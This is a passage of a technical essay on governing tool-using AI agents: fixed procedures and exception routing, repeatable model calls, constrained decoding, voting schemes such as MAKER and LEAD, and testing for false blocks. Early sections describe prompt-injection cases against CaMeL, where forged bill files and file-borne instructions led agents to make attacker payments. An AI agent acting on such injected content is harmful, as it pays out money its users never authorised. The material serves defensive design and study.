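This is true of any fixed procedure. Let o(x) be the information the procedure uses about case x, and g the rule that turns this information into an action. Then

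o(x₁) = o(x₂) ⇒ g(o(x₁)) = g(o(x₂))

If no single action is right for both cases, the procedure handles at least one of them wrongly. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the procedure picks the right action for the first case with probability p, it picks the right action for the second with probability at most 1 − p, so it still makes at least one error per pair on average.

CaMeL's security policies face the same problem. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, and an attacker may have replaced the file's contents. Software that tracks only where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file, so it has to allow both payments or block both. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can approve such uses of untrusted data in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the runs that had no attacks, but the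 forged-bill attack succeeded in two of the attacked runs. Without these approvals, the agent would have blocked the forged bill, but it also couldn't have paid real bills from files.

The argument is closely related to the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. It concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances in order to keep an outcome steady. If each response produces a different outcome for each disturbance, then

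number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

If a shop gets ten kinds of complaint and has four responses, for example, it will end up with at least three different outcomes, even if it wants only one, a properly settled claim. A fixed procedure has at most one response for each label it can give a case, so a short list of labels also limits its responses.

Giving the same label to cases that need the same action doesn't reduce what the agent can do. Customers can describe a cracked lid in a hundred ways, and one label is enough for all of them. The loss in capability depends on how many cases need an action that the procedure can't select.

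Adding branches reduces this loss, but a plan with enough branches no longer restricts what the agent does. In another banking task, the agent has to follow whatever instructions a file contains. In some runs without security policies, CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. The plan could then carry out any instruction in the file, and two attacks succeeded.

### Passing exceptions to an agent or a person

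A program that gets every exception wrong can still do better overall than a free agent, because the agent makes mistakes too. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests are standard and 10 are exceptions, like the customer with the cut hand. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the program gets every standard request right, while the agent gets 85% of standard requests and 60% of exceptions right. On average, the program gets 90 requests right and the agent gets 0.85 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 82.5. At these rates, the agent would do better only if exceptions made up more than 20% of requests.

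The loss might be avoidable if the program could identify exceptions and pass them to the free agent or a person. Suppose it flags seven of the ten exceptions but also flags nine standard requests by mistake.

| Who handles the requests | Correct out of 100 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Free agent handles all | 82.5 | 0.45 |
| Program handles all | 90 | 1.00 |
| Program, with flagged requests going to the free agent | 92.9 | 0.89 |
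| Program, with flagged requests going to a person who is always right | 97 | 1.00 |

The table assumes that the program flags the same requests in every run. Passing flagged requests on helps, but the three exceptions that the program doesn't flag still go wrong, however good the agent or person is. The argument therefore still applies to the step that decides what to flag. Flagging more requests would catch more exceptions, but the person already reads 16 requests per 100, nine of them unnecessarily. Sending the flagged requests to the agent instead saves the person that work but brings back some of the variation between runs, and the agent would still need a gate to enforce the $100 rule.

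The program's default action is therefore important. Trooskens and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether an insurer will pay for a type of diabetes and weight-loss drug. It approves patients with type 2 diabetes, and patients with a body mass index of at least 30 whose earlier treatment has failed. It sends a case to a person if the model extracts an implausible blood-sugar value, but denies every other request. A patient with a rare condition that the rules don't mention would get a denial instead of a review. It would be safer to deny requests only for reasons written in the rules and send any case the rules don't cover to a person.

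Alibaba's program for diagnosing app crashes refers a crash to a person if it can't match it to a place in the source code, and it doesn't draft a report if it finds no code change that could have caused the crash. Qiu and colleagues credit these two checks with reducing false reports from about 30% to 8%, although the figures come from company records, not a controlled test. When they removed the second check in a trial, the program identified a file that didn't exist as the cause.

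Such checks work when something is visibly missing. They wouldn't catch the customer with the cut hand, whose order and label both look normal. The shop could add an "injury" label once it knows about such cases, but they won't appear in its log of flagged requests, so someone has to read a random sample of the cases the program closed by itself to find them.

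## Making a single model call repeatable

When the shop's refund program asks the model to label a customer's message, the model may return "damaged" in one run and "other" in the next. Setting the temperature to zero makes such differences rarer but doesn't guarantee identical output, because the server's arithmetic can change with the number of other requests it is handling. Engineers can remove this variation, but responses are then somewhat slower. They can also force the output into a fixed format, which sometimes makes the answers worse.

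### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so it makes no random choices. The scores can still change slightly. A computer stores numbers with limited digits and rounds after every addition, so a sum depends on the order in which its terms are added.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4.

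| Order of addition | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One number after another | 1,000 + 4 → 1,000, then + 4 → 1,000, then + 4 → 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two halves, then their sum | 1,000 + 4 → 1,000 and 4 + 4 = 8, then 1,000 + 8 → 1,010 | 1,010 |

Real servers keep more digits, so their differences are far smaller.

The order changes because a server combines requests from many users into a batch to use its graphics processors (GPUs) more efficiently. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the GPU splits the sum into two halves and computes them in parallel so that half of its units don't sit idle. If the batch contains four requests, each unit adds all four numbers for one request in sequence. A customer's message can therefore get slightly different scores depending on who else is using the server.

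Such a small difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order. At the refund desk, the two tokens might be "refund" and "replacement". The model bases each later token on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text also changes, and the agent may act differently.

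*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly outputs diverge by running 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512, but after the first difference they had little in common. A one-word label therefore has much less opportunity to change than a long plan.

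The software that runs a model can also change its output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 256 school math problems at temperature zero, using two different routines for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. The two routines produced different text on 52% to 55% of the problems, depending on the length limit, compared with under 1% when the same routine ran twice. With the longer limit, accuracy was 90.2% with one routine and 92.6% with the other. A provider could therefore change much of an agent's output by updating this software, even if the model stayed the same.

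### Three ways to fix the arithmetic

In 2025, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, now offer it. The drawback is that the software can no longer divide the GPU's work in whichever way is fastest. In one test, Gond and colleagues found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication had a peak speed 63% lower than that of the standard routine.

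The slower routines also affect requests that don't need them, because all requests in a batch use the same routines. Gond and colleagues measured this with ten requests, then added an eleventh.

| Requests in the batch | Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10, none repeatable | Standard SGLang | 845 |
| 11, none repeatable | Standard SGLang | 931 |
| 11, one repeatable | SGLang's batch-invariant mode | 415 |
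| 11, one repeatable | LLM-42 | 911 |

LLM-42, their own system, avoids most of the cost by generating tokens quickly and checking them afterwards. For a request that must be repeatable, it works like this:

1. The server generates a group of draft tokens in the usual way, in whatever batch it has.
2. The same model processes the drafts again in a check that always has the same size, so the GPU always adds in the same order.
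3. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them.
4. If it doesn't, the server keeps the tokens before the first difference, replaces the next one with the token from the check, discards the rest and continues from there.

For example, if the first of three draft tokens matches and the second doesn't, the server keeps the first, takes the second from the check and generates the third again. It also replaces the intermediate results it stored for the drafts, because those could change later tokens. Every check adds at least one new token to the output.

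LLM-42 lets the operator request repeatability for individual calls. The shop could turn it on for the label, which determines the customer's options, and leave it off for the wording of the reply.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, controls the batch size instead. The server processes each prompt separately, then generates output in batches that it fills with dummy requests to keep their size constant (256 in their tests). The GPU can then use most of its standard routines, because they handle every position in a batch of a given size the same way.

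In tests on three large models, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works best on a busy server. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the fixed batch size exceeded 64, because almost all of the work went into dummy requests.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests, as long as the model, hardware, software and settings stay the same. They tested the real system on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each. But the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, so it could detect differences too small to change a token.

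When every request must be repeatable, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode on seven of eight workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant computation. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. On the Llama model, LLM-42 had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens in the eight workloads. In the later tests, it rejected 18% of draft tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Both teams' results support using LLM-42 when few requests need to be repeatable. CoRun is designed for large batches in which every request must be repeatable.

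All of these methods require control of the server. A company that buys access to a model from a provider usually has only a seed, a number that makes the program draw the same random numbers each time. The model's scores can still vary. OpenAI also returns a code that identifies its system's configuration, but according to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" output. The company can at least log the code and repeat its tests when the code changes.

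### Forcing the output into a format

The refund program accepts four labels and rejects anything else. With constrained decoding, the model can't produce anything else. Before each token, the software removes every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

P′(token) = P(token) / Z

Here P is the model's probability for an allowed token, and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. Developers often use the method to make a model write JSON, a standard text format for data and tool calls. In Verma's tests on vLLM, enforcing JSON reduced tokens per second by 5% to 21%.

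The format guarantees only that a program can read the answer, and it can hide a mistake. Suppose a customer received a grinder in the wrong color, so the right label is "other". Without constrained decoding, the model would answer "not as described" 50% of the time, "other" 30% and "damaged" 20%. Code would reject "not as described" because it isn't a valid label, and could send the case to a person. With constrained decoding, the model can still begin with "not", because "not delivered" is a valid label, but then it can continue only with "delivered". In half of the runs, the program records that the grinder never arrived.

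The right label still gets 30%, which agrees with a proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. If Y is the correct answer and fits the format, then

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y)

where Z₁ to Z_T are the totals of allowed probability at each of the answer's T tokens. None of them exceeds 1, so the correct answer never becomes less likely. The proof requires the prompt and any reasoning before the answer to be the same with and without the constraint. It also counts an unreadable answer as wrong, like any other wrong answer. For the shop, "not as described" is much the better failure, because the program can detect it.

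### Conflicting results on what a format costs

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a particular output format reduces accuracy and, if so, why. Any loss may come from asking for the format, since a model that has to write JSON may reason less well, or from enforcing it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free text with four formats, including JSON, and tested each format with and without enforcement. They attribute the loss in accuracy mainly to requesting a format. Verma made the same comparison for JSON on 200 school math problems and attributes the loss mainly to enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected format the same with and without enforcement, and found that enforcement helped. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

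| Study | Models and tasks | Asking for the format | Enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Average of six open-weight models on math, science and logic | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B on school math | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b on school math | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B on school math | −3.4 | −25.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Six Qwen models, joining the last letters of names | Same request in both conditions | +2.8 to +5.8 |

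Differences in scoring explain part of the conflict. When Lee and colleagues couldn't extract an answer from the required format, they searched the rest of the text for it, so a correct answer in broken JSON could still count. Nguyen and colleagues marked such answers wrong, so enforcement raised their scores whenever it repaired the format.

The constraints differed too. In the experiment in the table, Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason freely and constrained only its answer, while Lee and colleagues had the models reason inside the format. Nguyen and colleagues' constraints also specified properties of a valid answer, such as its type or length, which gives the model some help with the task.

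The effect of asking for JSON also depends on the task. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition math by 9.1 points in Lee and colleagues' test, but the same model gained 4.2 points on school math in Verma's. Models may have less capacity to attend to a format when the problems are harder, but the two tests also used different prompts.

Both explanations are too general. Verma's case against enforcement rests largely on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the data from Lee and colleagues, asking for a format does more harm on average than enforcing it, but enforcement can do far more harm in some cases. With GPT-5.4-nano, enforcing the XML data format cut accuracy on competition math by 59.4 points compared with free text, while enforcing JSON raised it by 2.2 points.

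*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. When only the prompt specified JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with 48.0% with enforcement. Every entry had a valid format in both conditions, so a format check would have caught none of the errors. Nearly all of the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180.

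Removing invalid tokens can't explain this drop by itself. The model's entries were already valid without enforcement, so a constraint that allowed every valid entry would have left them unchanged. The enforced format may have been stricter than the check used to score the entries, for example about spacing or field order, or the prompts or software may have differed. Verma's test of tool calls supports this reading. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid JSON every time, and enforcement didn't change their accuracy, which stayed at only about 55% of calls.

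An operator should therefore test its own model on its own task with free text, with a requested format, and with an enforced format. It should score whether the content is right separately from whether the format is valid.

### Reasoning before formatting

If the format makes answers worse, the model can first solve the problem in ordinary text and then put the answer into the format. At the refund desk, the first call would describe what happened to the grinder, and a second would turn that description into one of the four labels. A model with a separate thinking phase can do both in one call. Lee and colleagues report that separating the two tasks recovers most of the lost accuracy.

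Their results for writing quality show a similar pattern. Asking Qwen3-32B to write in LaTeX, a format for typesetting documents, lowered its quality score by 6.8 points, but letting it write freely and then convert the text lowered the score by only 0.5. With thinking turned on, SmolLM3-3B did worse with the two-step method, losing 12.9 points instead of 6.5, possibly because a weak model damages its own text while converting it.

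Ray recommends the same order, but the calendar experiment doesn't test how well a model converts its own answer. The 91.5% reported for late formatting comes from a program that repackaged the entries from the first condition, so it had to match that condition's score. If an answer is already readable, such a program is safer than a second model call because it can't change the content, and it avoids the time and cost of that call.

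Some recent commercial models may not need the extra step. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4-nano for a format without enforcing it raised average accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

### The case for keeping variety

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output is the wrong default goal. They believe that reducing a model's many possible answers to one hides what the model can do and how it can fail. They report four kinds of evidence:

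- Models that look perfectly reliable in single deterministic runs often fail when the researchers reword, reorder or add noise to the prompt.
- Some abilities appear as models grow larger when researchers sample many answers, but not when they take only the most likely one.
- Methods that compare several lines of reasoning become less accurate when every line has to be the same.
- Rare dangerous answers show up only when researchers sample many times and vary the prompt.

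This evidence is strongest against testing an agent with a single run. An error that occurs in one run in 200 will probably not appear if each task is run only once. But some of the findings come from combining repeated sampling with changes to the prompt, which an operator can also make when testing a deterministic agent.

The evidence against repeatable arithmetic is weaker, and repeatable arithmetic doesn't require the model to take the most likely token. CoRun gives each request its own seeded random numbers and was tested at a temperature of 0.6. The same seed always gives the same answer, but different seeds can give different ones. The shop could run a message with 200 seeds, find the one that produces a bad refund, and reproduce the mistake exactly while fixing it.

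An agent can also generate varied solutions and then choose among them in a fixed way. It might draft five ways to settle a claim, each with its own fixed seed. Ordinary code then discards the drafts that break a rule and picks one of the rest by a fixed procedure. The same seeds will produce the same drafts next time, so the decision will also be the same. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite a method that samples several solutions to a math problem and chooses the answer by vote. Both methods require several model calls instead of one.

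Another objection to making an agent deterministic is that an attack that works once will work every time. Random output offers little protection, however, since an attacker whose message fails can send it again. A gate that checks the refund is a better defense whether or not the agent is deterministic.

### What repeatability does not fix

A repeatable call gives the same output only for identical input. "The lid is cracked" and "it came in two pieces" are different inputs, so the model may consistently give them different labels. Two customers who write the same sentence will also have different inputs if the prompt includes their names or the date. The shop can reduce such differences by leaving facts the model doesn't need out of the prompt, but it still has to test how the model handles different wordings.

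An agent's input also includes its tools and what they return. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't stop a web page or a database row from changing, or a tool from timing out. To repeat a whole run, the operator has to save everything the model received at each step, including the list of tools, the retrieved documents and the tool results. An engineer can then replay the step where a refund went wrong and change one sentence in the prompt. If the call is repeatable, any difference in the output comes from that sentence.

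If a repeatable call gets an input wrong, it gets it wrong every time. Suppose again that the model returns "damaged" in 95% of runs and "other" in 5%. If the message is about a cracked lid, always taking the more likely label avoids an unnecessary referral to a person. But if the customer cut her hand on the lid, her case never reaches a person.

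## Making decisions agree by voting

The shop's refund program requests one label from the model and acts on it. It could instead take a vote by requesting several labels and acting on the most common one. Voting makes decisions agree from run to run, and it makes them more accurate when the right answer is more likely than any single mistake. But it makes a mistake almost certain if that mistake is the model's most likely answer. In two 2026 tests on agents that use tools, voting added no more than two percentage points to accuracy.

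### Voting until one answer leads

In a simple majority vote, the program collects a fixed number of answers and picks the most common one. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. *EMS* (2026) proposes stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result, which saves model calls.

Another rule keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose there are two possible answers and each call is right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

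p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of the two answers. Those chances add up to 1, which gives

chance of choosing the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

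With p = 0.9, small changes in k matter a great deal over a long task.

| Lead required (k) | Right on one step | 1,000 steps without an error | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single call) | 90% | Practically 0% | 1 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 25% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 86% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 98% | 6.2 |

Voting until one answer leads by three votes is more accurate than taking the majority of seven votes, which is 99.73% accurate. It also uses about half as many calls, because it makes extra calls only when the vote is close.

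If the refund desk's model labels a message "damaged" in 95% of calls and "other" in 5%, a single call gives "other" one time in 20. Repeating the call until one label is three votes ahead reduces that to about one in 6,900. If the shop's model calls are repeatable, each vote needs its own seed, because otherwise every vote would be the same.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When asked to write out the whole solution, leading models of the time mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

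The MAKER system gives each move to a separate model call. The call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The program collects votes on the move and resulting position together until one answer leads by three.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before counting votes. It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including a position that doesn't contain every disk exactly once. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

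MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution when the winning move must lead by two votes, and a 99.9% chance when it must lead by three.

The run needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. In theory, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead increases with the logarithm of that number. But this holds only if the program votes on small steps. If each call handles m steps, the cost is multiplied by roughly

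1 / p^(m−1)

because long answers rarely match exactly. With p = 0.9, ten steps per call would cost about 2.6 times as much as one, and 100 steps about 34,000 times as much.

This task lacked most of the difficulty of an ordinary agent's work. The prompt gave a complete procedure, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. The researchers also knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure error rates and choose k beforehand. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test how reliably models carry out instructions. In a preliminary experiment that gave no procedure, agents split multiplication problems into parts themselves and voted on the results. They solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

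One move in the Hanoi run took 18 votes. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers for it. Both result from reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, and both illegally move disk 13 onto that peg. The resulting position is written differently in each, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. This split may have helped the right answer win. A gate that checked the puzzle's rules would have rejected both without a vote.

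### When the wrong answer is more likely

Under the same formula, voting makes the right answer less likely when p is below one half. For example, the model might return the right label, "other", in only 40% of calls and "damaged" in 60% for the customer who cut her hand on the lid.

| Lead required | Right label | Outcome consistency | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single call) | 40% | 0.04 | 1 |
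| 3 | 23% | 0.29 | 8 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.59 | 19 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.93 | 48 |

Each increase in the required lead makes the program more consistent and less often right.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If the model gives it 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer will win a large enough vote. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance of choosing the right answer falls to zero as the number of votes grows.

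*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which accuracy rose and then fell as voting used more model calls. This can happen when a test mixes easy questions, on which a few votes are enough, with hard ones, on which more votes make a common mistake more likely to win.

### Errors that later steps can't undo

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such a mistake in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides on a strip with one empty cell. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position, and returned one move and a new position.

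OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting then settled on a wrong position, and every later call started from it. Nothing in a later call's prompt showed what the position should have been, so the error was permanent.

Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model more context when the votes disagree:

1. The program collects several votes on the next step and accepts the answer if they are unanimous.
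2. Otherwise, the model works out eight steps in a row, starting once from the current position and once from the previous one. The program discards any sequence that contradicts the step already taken.
3. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current step, and the program continues until one answer leads by three.

Starting earlier helps because some steps are hard only when the model starts with them. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

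The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle, and the average number of tokens per attempt.

| Checkers per side | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD | Tokens with voting | Tokens with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 100% | 1.0 million | 3.8 million |
| 12 | 16% | 56% | 1.3 million | 5.6 million |
| 13 | 0% | 76% | 1.5 million | 7.0 million |

LEAD sometimes does worse than voting. With a Qwen model at n = 14, voting solved every puzzle and LEAD solved 84%. LEAD also can't correct an error if the first votes are unanimously wrong. To make a unanimous error less likely for GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes to 70, and each solution then took 43.5 million tokens.

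A simple check might have fixed much of the problem with less computation. In the reported errors, o4-mini usually dropped a checker from a long row of the same color, which made the new position too short. MAKER's format check would reject such a position, but the voting system in this comparison didn't have one.

### Why votes share errors

In the formula, every vote is independent and has the same chance of being right. In practice, the model gets some inputs wrong in almost every call. Suppose the refund model labels 90 of every 100 messages correctly in 95% of calls, and the other ten correctly in only 20%. Its average accuracy is 87.5%. Putting p = 0.875 and k = 3 into the formula predicts 99.7% accuracy after voting, but the true figure is 90.1% because voting gets nearly all of the ten harder messages wrong.

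*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as the number of votes grows, the share of wrong decisions approaches the share of cases on which the voters are more often wrong than right.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the correlation ρ between voters' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means a second vote adds nothing. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, math solutions, programs and answers were correct. Repeated samples from the same model had a median ρ of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a vote among three such samples barely reduced losses. Open models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6.

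In a simplified version of their model, where all voters are equally accurate, the error that remains after unlimited votes is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.84 leaves an error rate of about 18%, and a correlation of 0.6 leaves about 14%. A single voter's error rate is 20%.

MAKER's success is consistent with these results. Its steps were easy and similar, so most errors were occasional slips that other calls didn't repeat. The correlated errors come from harder judgments, where a model may misunderstand the question every time.

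Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping varied widely between models, which is a reason to mix them. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though the vote also included weaker models. Changing the prompt may not be enough either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) rejects giving each attempt at a competition math problem a different solving strategy.

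### Which decisions an agent can vote on

A program can count votes only if it can detect when two answers are the same. This is easy when the answer is a label, a yes or no, a date, an amount or the name of a tool. Short actions may need only minor text cleanup. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) ignores capitalization, extra spaces and final punctuation, so "Go to kitchen." and "go to kitchen" count as the same action.

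When a tool call has several arguments, voting on each one separately can produce a combination that no model call proposed. Suppose two of five model calls propose a $140 refund if the customer returns the grinder, and the other three propose $50, $60 and $70 if she keeps it. Separate votes would choose $140, the most common amount, and let her keep the grinder. The program should compare whole proposals, or vote only on the type of settlement and let code calculate the amount.

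Plans, emails and explanations rarely match word for word. For free-form financial answers, *PoTRE* (2026) used another model to pick the candidate whose meaning was most common. That model's choice can also be wrong or vary between runs.

Voting on complete runs is possible only if the runs change nothing. If each run pays a refund, the shop can't run its agent on a claim three times and keep the majority result. It has to collect votes on proposals before one passes the gate, or run the agent on copies of its systems.

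### Tests on agents that use tools

*Don't Overthink It* tested voting on each action in MiniHouse, an interactive household task. The success rate was 36.7% with one call per action and 37.8% with either four or eight. The margin of error was about ten points, so voting could have helped or hurt. Eight votes per action raised the number of calls per task from about six to 49. Taking more votes only when the first ones disagreed gave the same 37.8% success rate with 14 to 16 calls.

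*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* simulated voting on the final answers of agents that searched documents to answer questions. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.1 to 0.7 points for three commercial models. The paper compares this with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier work on single responses, and attributes the difference to early wrong actions, which commit an agent to a wrong path. Tasks on which the model behaved consistently accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama's, which fits Llama's larger gain.

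When a program can't tell which proposals match, a second model can choose among them. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn and a stronger model pick one. On 89 command-line tasks, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four proposals and 55.2% with eight. The success rate of K2-Horizon-375B rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. Both models also solved more tasks repeatedly across four attempts.

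The second model may pick an action that only one sample proposed, so this method isn't voting. It used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Some of the gain probably comes from the stronger model's knowledge. One of the two selecting models, Kimi-K3, completes about 88% of these tasks by itself in public tests with different agent software, so an operator should check whether using it as the agent would be simpler.

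### Using disagreement as a warning

Votes may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, three of the four models were right 87% to 88% of the time when all three runs gave the same answer, which happened on 54% to 62% of questions. If a person reviewed every question on which GPT-5's runs disagreed, they would review about 45 of every 100, although a majority vote would have answered roughly 31 of those correctly. Gemini 3 Pro was only slightly more accurate when its runs agreed (73.4%) than it was overall (72.2%).

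As with a judge's threshold, the best number of votes to require depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai found that thresholds chosen to minimize expected losses reduced losses on new cases by about 16% compared with majority voting. More than four-fifths of that reduction came from weighing harms and error rates, and the rest from allowing for shared errors.

Suppose the refund model returns "other" in 40% of calls when a customer reports an injury, and in 5% of calls when only the lid is cracked. With five independent calls per message, the shop could choose among these rules.

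| Send the case to a person if | Injuries sent to a person | Ordinary cracked lids sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| At least three calls return "other" | 32% | 0.1% |
| At least two calls return "other" | 66% | 2% |
| Any call returns "other" | 92% | 23% |

A shop that worries about missed injuries could accept the extra reviews under the last rule. But if the model labels an injury "damaged" in every call, the votes will be unanimous, and none of these rules will send the case to a person.

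## Testing whether capability was lost, before release and in use

A shop that sends every doubtful case to a person will catch more injuries, but more customers with an ordinary cracked lid will have to wait. To find out how much capability a governance layer takes away, the operator has to compare the agent's work with and without it on the same tasks. Reliably detecting a small loss, such as a drop in task completion from 80% to 77%, takes about 2,940 tasks per version of the agent, or perhaps 1,050 if the operator compares results task by task. The operator also has to check what the agent does when its rules leave no honest way to answer. Testing has to continue after release, because a new model or rule can make earlier results obsolete.

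### Comparing the agent with and without the layer

Both versions of the agent should have the same model, tools, starting data and limits on time and tokens. They should run on copies of the shop's systems, since the version without the layer may break rules. Any retries the layer causes count against the same limits. If the layer needs a larger budget to work well, the operator should also test the version without the layer on that budget. Otherwise, the test can't separate the layer's effect from that of extra model calls.

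The tasks should include both ordinary requests and permitted requests close to a limit, such as refunds of $99 and $100, where false blocks are likely. Each task should run several times with each version, in random order, so that a provider's update or a busy server affects both versions equally.

The operator can check the test by running the version without the layer twice, as if it were two different versions. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, something other than the layer is affecting them. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, included a similar check in a study of how often agents fail together. In one experiment with three agents, they replaced only one agent between conditions and measured how closely the failures of the other two coincided. As expected, this did not change in any of 15 statistical comparisons.

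The operator should then add the layer's components one at a time, for instance the rule gate, then the judge, then voting. It should also try removing each component from the complete layer, because two components that block the same actions may make each other look unnecessary. Testing only the whole layer can hide a bad component. In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, completion rose even though one of the four gates was wrong far more often than it was right.

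These tests need live runs. A replayed log can show that a gate would have blocked a cancellation at step 4, but the rest of the log records what happened after the cancellation went through. A live agent might have tried something else after being blocked, and the log doesn't contain that attempt. Ray's proof that old logs can't, in general, determine the best trade-off for a live agent applies here too. Replay is still an easy way to find obvious false blocks before the live test.

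### What to record

Task completion alone can't show whether a layer made the work slower or shifted it to people.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Compliant task completion | Tasks finished correctly with no rule broken, divided by all tasks started |
| False blocks | Refusals or changes that a reviewer finds unnecessary, in a random sample |
| Escalations | Tasks sent to a person, the minutes spent on them, and whether the person was needed |
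| Retries | Proposals that follow a refusal in the same run |
| Time | From the request to the final result, including any wait for approval |
| Cost | Model calls, judges and staff time, divided by compliant completions |
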